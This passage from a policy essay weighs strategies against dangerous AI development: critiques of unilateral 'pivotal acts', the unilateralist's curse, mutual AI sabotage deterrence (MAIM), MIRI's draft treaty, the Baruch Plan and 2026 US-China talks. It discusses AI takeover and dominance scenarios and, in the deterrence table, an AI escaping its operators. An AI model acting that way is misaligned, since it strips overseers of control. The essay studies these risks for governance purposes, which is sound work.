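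Christiano also disputes that one AI would suddenly be able to build microscopic machines in a world that otherwise looks like today's. He expects that slightly weaker systems would already have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed research and development. He thinks AI will be useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. People could check that research, since in almost every field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. A group that uses AI this way can examine a proposal before acting on it, but operators have little time to check anything once their AI is destroying chips.

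Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses begin with an AI laboratory gaining overwhelming force and using it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano's other objection is that the same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. In his view, preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how politics works, and he does not think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

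He concedes that a policy strong enough to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its probability much higher than Yudkowsky's probability that humanity survives. If a person gives humanity a 1 percent chance of surviving and the policy a 5 percent chance of passing, for example, giving up on the policy as too unlikely makes little sense. The comparison is not quite fair, because a government could pass the policy and still fail to prevent the disaster, but the policy would only have to work one time in five to match the 1 percent.

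Christiano's alternative depends on progress being gradual. If one AI could outgrow all the others within days, the others would have little time to use up the free energy or persuade anyone. The alternative also depends on how well people can harden the world against attack, because many well-aligned AIs are not much help if a single attacker can do irreversible damage before they respond.

### The unilateralist's curse

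Critch and Christiano worry largely about how other people would react to a group that tried to stop everyone else. There is also a statistical reason for caution, which holds even if nobody reacts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want the best for the world and could each do something that affects everyone, but who can misjudge the effects. If each one acts whenever its own judgment is favorable, a single favorable judgment is enough for the action to happen. With many actors, the most optimistic judgment is likely to be too optimistic.

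Suppose five actors could each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The table compares this with a rule that nobody acts unless a majority is in favor.

| Actors able to act | Chance of a harmful act if each decides alone | Chance if a majority must agree |
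|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

The case for stopping later developers rests on the prediction that other groups will soon catch up with the first. If so, more groups will also be able to attempt a pivotal act, which raises the chance that one of them attempts a bad one. Several states can already take less ambitious measures, such as sabotaging a data center.

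The calculation assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance of a harmful act would stay at 10 percent however many actors there were, but a vote would not reduce it. Real cases should fall between full independence and a perfect match.

In one of the paper's historical examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat acted for the same reason people give for stopping later AI developers, that somebody worse might get there first. In 1939 he realized that uranium might make an explosive of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British bomb project. He later left the American project,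 having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do so. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing dangerous evidence may itself be dangerous. An actor who cannot consult the others can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favor, and discount its own judgment accordingly. In the paper's example, the true values of possible acts and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of an act's value is above zero, but the threshold for each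 actor rises to 0.54 when there are two and to 1 when there are four.

The actors can also keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. They could defer to existing laws, although national laws do not help when the actors are nations. Or they could hold a vote, or act only if they think they would win one. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

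It is unclear who should vote on a pivotal act. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea. In AI, this would exclude a company that stopped short of AGI out of caution, along with billions of people the act would affect. A nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably should not get a vote, since it gives up nothing by taking part.

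The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. If five governments must all ratify a beneficial treaty and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has the same 41 percent chance of failing. The paper's real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Critch's pivotal process has this problem if it works only once every major state has joined, and less so if it still reduces the danger when some states stay out.

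The main objection Bostrom and colleagues consider to their own proposal is that progress has often come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They also accept that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, more caution could make things worse.

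Such pressures are strong against pivotal acts, which would be illegal, dangerous and likely to provoke governments. A laboratory might not dare to attempt an act it judged beneficial, which would make the real chance of a mistaken act lower than the formula gives. The same pressures would also hold back an act that was needed, which is what Yudkowsky fears. They should have the least effect on the groups that are most confident in their own judgment, and some of those groups will be confident because they have made a mistake.

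## Mutual threats of sabotage between states

A company that wanted to stop every competitor would have to overpower the rest of the world. A state that only wants to avoid being dominated needs much less power, because it can threaten to damage its rivals' AI projects and accept that they can damage its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) bases Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. The threat falls mainly on whoever is ahead. A laboratory that used its AI to burn everyone else's GPUs would be making the kind of bid for dominance that states would use MAIM to prevent. For terrorists and other small groups, the paper instead proposes restricting access to advanced chips and other AI capabilities.

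### Why rivals might attack a leading project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, to threaten rival states whether or not its builders keep control of it. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it could let the builders develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that one state might use superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence. They think a promise of peaceful use would reassure nobody, which is another case of the commitment problem.

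They also argue that sabotage is feasible. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as lax, and say powerful states could cut off access to the best chips for months or years. Intelligence services and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it.

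Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the others. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and argue that it might keep up by stealing American models and could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, agreed that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small.

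### How the threat would work

An *escalation ladder* is a series of increasingly severe measures that a state can climb one step at a time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder runs from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical damage to AI infrastructure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists possible Chinese measures against the United States, from mildest to most severe:

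1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the country.

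He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. A state would probably start near the top of this list, which would give the other side time to negotiate before a full war.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways for states to keep threats of sabotage from escalating. States should discuss which projects they would find intolerable and tie their threats to specific national security interests. They should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see the protection as a threat. They should also let others verify their activities, for instance through checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

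Under MAIM, states are therefore meant to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney says a supporter of MAIM might recommend that American laboratories forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what the laboratories were doing and interfere by hacking instead of with missiles. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay thinks states could enforce some of this vulnerability by threatening to attack anyone who builds a large underground data center.

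### Red lines

A *red line* is a step that one state has warned would provoke it to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, which they think would clearly justify sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney adds in his later review that recursion is a matter of degree. If AI systems do nearly all of a laboratory's research but people still approve each experiment, it is unclear whether the laboratory has crossed the line.

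Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft and is more careful because of that uncertainty.

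These examples show that a vague threat can discourage actions that the actor knows are hostile. A country that shuts down another's power grid knows it has attacked, but a company that automates a little more of its research each month may think it is doing ordinary business, and its government may not be following the details. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They want continuing talks to clarify the thresholds, and say that if talks fail, small attacks can show a rival that it has gone too far.

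### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters a nuclear power from attacking another because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state disables a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls this an inversion of MAD. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

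Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and doubt that MAIM meets them.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual |
| Visibility | The victim sees the missiles in time to react | A state may hide its data centers, and outsiders may misjudge an AI's abilities |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | An AI could imitate another country's methods |
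| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Developers can rebuild or move their training |
| Control | Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | An AI may escape its operators |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow | Few states have adopted the idea |

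Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics judge MAIM as if it were a threat of retaliation. A state that sabotages a project does not need weapons that survive an AI-enabled attack, because it acts before anyone can launch one. They also think MAIM works without *attribution*, meaning knowledge of who carried out the sabotage, because a government may hesitate to fund a project that it expects somebody to wreck.

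This answers the objection about surviving forces, but the reply about attribution conflicts with another part of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If sabotage causes a training run to produce a poor model but the developers blame their own code, they get no warning. If they suspect sabotage but blame the wrong country, their government may retaliate against it.

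The reply also does not show that sabotage would succeed or that a state would dare to attempt it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

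Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at RAND, doubt the threat for military reasons too. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to disrupt, but this depends on there being a few very large data centers. A state that only wants to delay one project needs to hit far fewer targets than a state trying to end its rival's whole AI industry. The RAND researchers also note that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block the attack. A saboteur would have to act early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

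### Too little to lose, too little time

The RAND researchers also doubt that threats of sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that gives up its AI program loses as much as one whose program is wrecked by a rival, and continuing at least offers some chance of winning. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would not harm a dedicated rival enough to stop it racing. Abecassis examines what deterrence would require in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives his own views and not the institute's.

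Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against such a state. It would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research. If the threats were aimed at an intelligence recursion, it might choose a less dangerous method. If it refused all inspection and kept strengthening its defenses, other states would know it was hostile.

The best part of this reply is its point about aiming the threat. The RAND objection assumes that the threatened state must either give up all its AI work or risk all of it. If rivals demand only that it keep people in charge of AI research, it can comply and still sell AI products, use AI in its armed forces and train new models. It would then have a lot to lose by continuing the forbidden research. This works only if rivals can tell allowed research from forbidden research, and if the state believes they will leave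 the allowed research alone.

Abecassis's other objection is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that if it did take only days or weeks, inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. But an earlier red line would also catch more projects that would never have become dangerous. Delaney sees a narrow window between progress so fast that China will not notice in time and progress so slow that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage for China to fear.

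### Acting on bad intelligence

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence. In his example, American officials see China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. They might order sabotage, and China might retaliate. They might also make the opposite mistake, missing a new model design and letting China reach superintelligence unopposed.

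Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. New algorithms can matter as much as chips and data centers but are harder to see; in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies and inspectors to track. States have to watch many laboratories at once, some with several sites. Finally, spying is itself provocative, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

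The two countries would not be equally able to monitor each other's work. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although many Chinese companies publish their models. A government that can see little of its rival's work may assume the worst. Each side may also attack first because it fears that the other is about to attack its project. The RAND researchers likewise warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watch each other with near-paranoid intensity.

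Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM makes conflict less likely by adding inspections, warnings and milder steps that states can take before severe ones.

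### Whether announcing the threat would help

That answer depends on the prediction that states would attack anyway. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance of all three.

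His numbers also imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and a 17 percent chance that the United States would then refuse to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and he admits that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. If he is roughly right, large-scale sabotage is less likely than not, and in the other 58 percent of cases a policy of threatening sabotage could start a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

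Mazarr's assessment from early 2026 supports the same conclusion. He writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. He says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe experts who see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Neither side seemed to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that governments will change their minds once a recursion begins, and Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change everything.

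Announcing a threat can still do some good, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. If intelligence services are going to prepare sabotage anyway, it is also safer for the other side to know what would provoke them. But the policy might cause extra attacks, and whether the benefit outweighs them depends on what rivals can observe, as the invented numbers below illustrate. These numbers are based on the assumptions that a state feels more pressure to carry out a threat it has announced, and that it also makes more mistakes without inspections.

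| | No announced threat | Threat without inspections | Threat with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bids for dominance | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Attack if it bids | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Mistaken attack if it does not | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| **Overall chance of an attack** | 21% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| **Chance of a bid that nobody attacks** | 30% | 5% | 5% |

In this example the threat halves the number of bids but does not reduce the number of attacks. Without inspections, attacks would become less common than with no threat only if the threat cut the chance of a bid from 50 percent to below about 16 percent. But the threat also makes unopposed bids much rarer. The extra attacks could be acceptable to someone who thinks an unopposed bid would probably end in extinction or permanent domination, but not to someone who expects attacks to lead to nuclear war.

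The announcement may also change what governments regard as acceptable. Wildeford and Delaney note that training a large model is now normal, while firing missiles at a data center is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect and want governments to become warier of building superintelligence and more tolerant of efforts to disrupt it, just as people came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. This shift would make it easier to stop a real bid for dominance. It would also give a government an excuse to sabotage a competitor's ordinary AI industry, because the same vague red lines would make it hard to disprove an accusation of seeking dominance.

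Threatened states would have good reasons to hide and protect their projects. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation, strengthening its data centers against attack and keeping rivals unsure of its progress. Arnold expects states to spread false information that makes them look further behind than they are. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent, but a rival could not easily tell why a laboratory was well defended. Stronger security also keeps criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models, which *Superintelligence Strategy* itself aims to prevent.

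### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then build on that promise to cooperate in other ways, for example against terrorists who want biological weapons. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, watch the other closely, and protect its AI infrastructure by dispersing, concealing and defending it. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage conflict by making the American AI industry better able to survive disruption. Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM.

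Mazarr bases his proposal on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give one country total dominance. If he is right, threats of sabotage address a danger that will probably never arise. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, a state on the verge of being dominated has little reason to keep a promise not to attack. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

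Under his plan, each country would conceal its own AI projects while trying to learn as much as possible about the other's, but the two countries cannot both succeed at this. Strong defenses would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also rule out milder options such as hacking a training run. A frightened government would then have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles.

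Verification would make either approach safer. Delaney thinks mutual deterrence could last for years only if each side could check that the other was complying, because otherwise both would feel pressure to break out first. Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as the way to get verification, since states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason. But a state under threat may also refuse inspections, because a rival could use a list of data centers made for inspectors to choose targets.

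## Agreed limits backed by force

When states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, each can keep building until a rival objects. Yudkowsky instead wants all states, including the one in the lead, to stop together and to use force only against those that carry on.

In the March 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that the states behind the ban would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country that had never joined. Nuclear powers among them, he wrote, should also be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would make large training runs less likely.

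One critic, commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the proposal would commit governments in advance to strikes even on nuclear powers. The critic urged people to reject "naive utilitarianism", which here means endorsing extreme acts whenever a rough calculation favors them. Yudkowsky's position, like his willingness to accept a very dangerous pivotal act, depends heavily on his belief that disaster is otherwise almost certain.

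Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated the call in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that building superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. They propose gathering the most powerful chips in places that several powers could monitor, and banning anyone from keeping more than about eight of the best 2024 GPUs elsewhere. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If a country insisted on building a large data center, they say, other countries should ask it to stop, then warn it, and finally destroy the data center, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation.

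### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They offer their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

The paper proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped while others continued, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the paper calls for nearly every country to join. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The Council could adopt new measures only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections.

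The main limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
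| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

People could go on using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a forbidden run of that size on a legal private cluster would be very slow. A run of 10²² operations would take about a week.

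Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders, while inspectors would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant device that reliably reports what a chip is doing.

Limits on computation weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the estimate holds, developers could match it within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months, and with an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP after about five and a half years. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language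 models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

The drafters would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would encourage whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They expect the halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years.

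Members who suspected a violation would first go through a dispute process. They could then use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and if those failed, "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would face the same escalating pressure if they worked toward superintelligence. The drafters want members to promise at least not to impede reasonable measures against such countries.

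### What consent changes

Supporters have good reasons to think agreed limits would be safer than one group stopping everyone else. The commitment problem is smaller if the leader stops too, because nobody has to trust a promise from a country about to become unstoppable. Enforcement would not require a powerful AI that could go wrong during the attempt. Because the rules would be public and governments would enforce them, companies would also have less reason for the fears that Critch expects a secret plan to cause.

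The limits would also give states clearer red lines than MAIM does. Under the draft, members would presume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to guess a rival's intentions or decide whether its research had become automated enough to justify an attack.

Someone would still have to establish that a run had exceeded the limit. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission for a declared run, but a dispute is more likely to concern an undeclared one. *Challenge inspections*, which let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, need the approval of both members of the Executive Council. If that rule covers sites in the two leading countries, either could block an inspection on its own territory. These inspections are modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an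 inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it.

The United States and China would therefore end up judging each other. The drafters expect this, and would have the two countries verify and enforce compliance in parallel, each using its own intelligence services. But a state acting on its own intelligence can make the same mistakes with an agreement as without one. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have, although the chief UN weapons inspector had said he needed a few more months. The two governments cited Iraq's breaches of rules agreed in earlier UN resolutions, but the Security Council had not agreed to the war.

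A member that refused to continue would be hard to stop in time. Because the drafters let countries keep their chips, a country could expel the inspectors and start a large training run soon afterwards. The drafters acknowledge this and say dismantling the chips and the factories might extend the delay to a decade or more. They judged this politically harder, and they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

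### Countries that refuse

The drafters compare their agreement with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. By the standards of arms control, four exceptions in half a century is a good result. But the drafters think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their agreement would have to prevent every exception.

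Most nuclear powers cannot make advanced AI chips, so a coalition that included the United States and China could slow their AI development without violence. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is a delicate case because China claims it. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the NPT by letting inspectors visit its nuclear plants.

If a nuclear power had enough chips and refused to stop, the coalition would have to choose between tolerating the project and risking a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose to attack the data center. The draft's main provisions leave the choice to the members, who might disagree about it. If the refusing power were the United States or China, the kind of coalition the drafters describe would not exist.

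A strike on a country that never joined the agreement would still be unilateral, however many states supported it, because under the law of treaties an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. Authorization by the UN Security Council would make some difference. UN members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions, which amounts to a kind of consent in advance. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a strike, and none of them would authorize an attack on itself.

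Support from many states should still reduce the danger. A country facing the coalition is less likely to expect help if it retaliates, and members can correct errors in one another's intelligence. Requiring several governments to agree also guards against the unilateralist's curse, though it lets one mistaken or self-interested government block action against a dangerous project.

### The Baruch Plan

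The United States proposed an agreement of this kind in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Running such a plant without the authority would be a violation, so nobody would have to prove that a country intended to build a weapon. A country that seized a plant would still need time to make bombs, and the others could respond in the meantime.

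Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a stricter version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

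Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and it feared that the American plan would preserve the American monopoly. Under Baruch's terms, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own program while the United States kept its bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough. The Americans feared that they would disarm and then discover that the Soviet Union had cheated. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

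On 30 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The plan might have failed even with better terms, because Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb program and may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms.

The MIRI draft avoids some of the Soviet Union's objections. China would keep a veto, and both countries would stop at the same time, before either had a superintelligence. But the United States has stronger models and would keep using them, so Chinese officials might still see the agreement as a way to preserve an American lead. American officials could object to giving up the chance to extend that lead, which the draft lists among the drawbacks.

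The veto is the harder problem. Baruch removed it so that the authority could punish any violator, and the Soviet Union would not accept that. The drafters keep it so that both leading countries might join, but this leaves the agreement with no collective way to punish either of them. If China or the United States cheated, the final safeguard would be a threat from the other, much as under MAIM. Inspections would make that threat less prone to error, but they might still miss a determined cheat. The Soviet biological weapons program is the most discouraging evidence on that point.

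### Where official talks stand in December 2026

No government has proposed a halt like the one in the MIRI draft. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue".

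Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to notify each other of accidents rather than govern AI together. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

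After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he also promotes open-source AI, and an agreement could not recall models that developers had already released.

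AI companies have asked for more than either government has offered. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's Amodei urged Congress to let the US government halt development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. These measures would slow American companies by weeks or months, whereas the MIRI draft might stop everyone for decades. Amodei also supports bills to tighten chip export controls, which would slow China without its consent.

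Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces have been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to limit AI. Even those talks have moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about the memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

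## Whether a move against a rival would start a war

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on little more than talks. A government that fears a rival's AI project may therefore have to either tolerate it or act against it, and acting could start a war. Political scientists' models of why states attack rivals that are gaining strength also help explain why states usually hold back.

### War as a commitment problem

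War destroys people and wealth, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the fighting would have given them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments still fail to agree. Two of his answers are that they hide or exaggerate their strength, and that they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. He calls the second the commitment problem and thinks it explains preventive war.

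When one state is about to become stronger and cannot commit to respecting the current division of territory and influence, the declining state has to compare a war it might win today with the worse terms it will have to accept later. Fearon stresses that the declining state can attack because it fears that later peace, without expecting an invasion or misjudging anyone's strength or motives. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

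This example of Fearon's model uses invented numbers. Two states dispute a prize that yields 1 now and 1 in every later period. Each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so the whole prize is worth 10. The winner of a war takes all of it. One of the states is declining, and its chance of winning is 50 percent now and 10 percent from the next period on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 5 (half of 10) minus the cost of fighting. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole first payment of 1 now. From the next period on, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could expect from a war it would probably lose, which is 1 minus the cost of fighting, or nothing once that cost reaches 1.

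| Cost of fighting to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | Wait |

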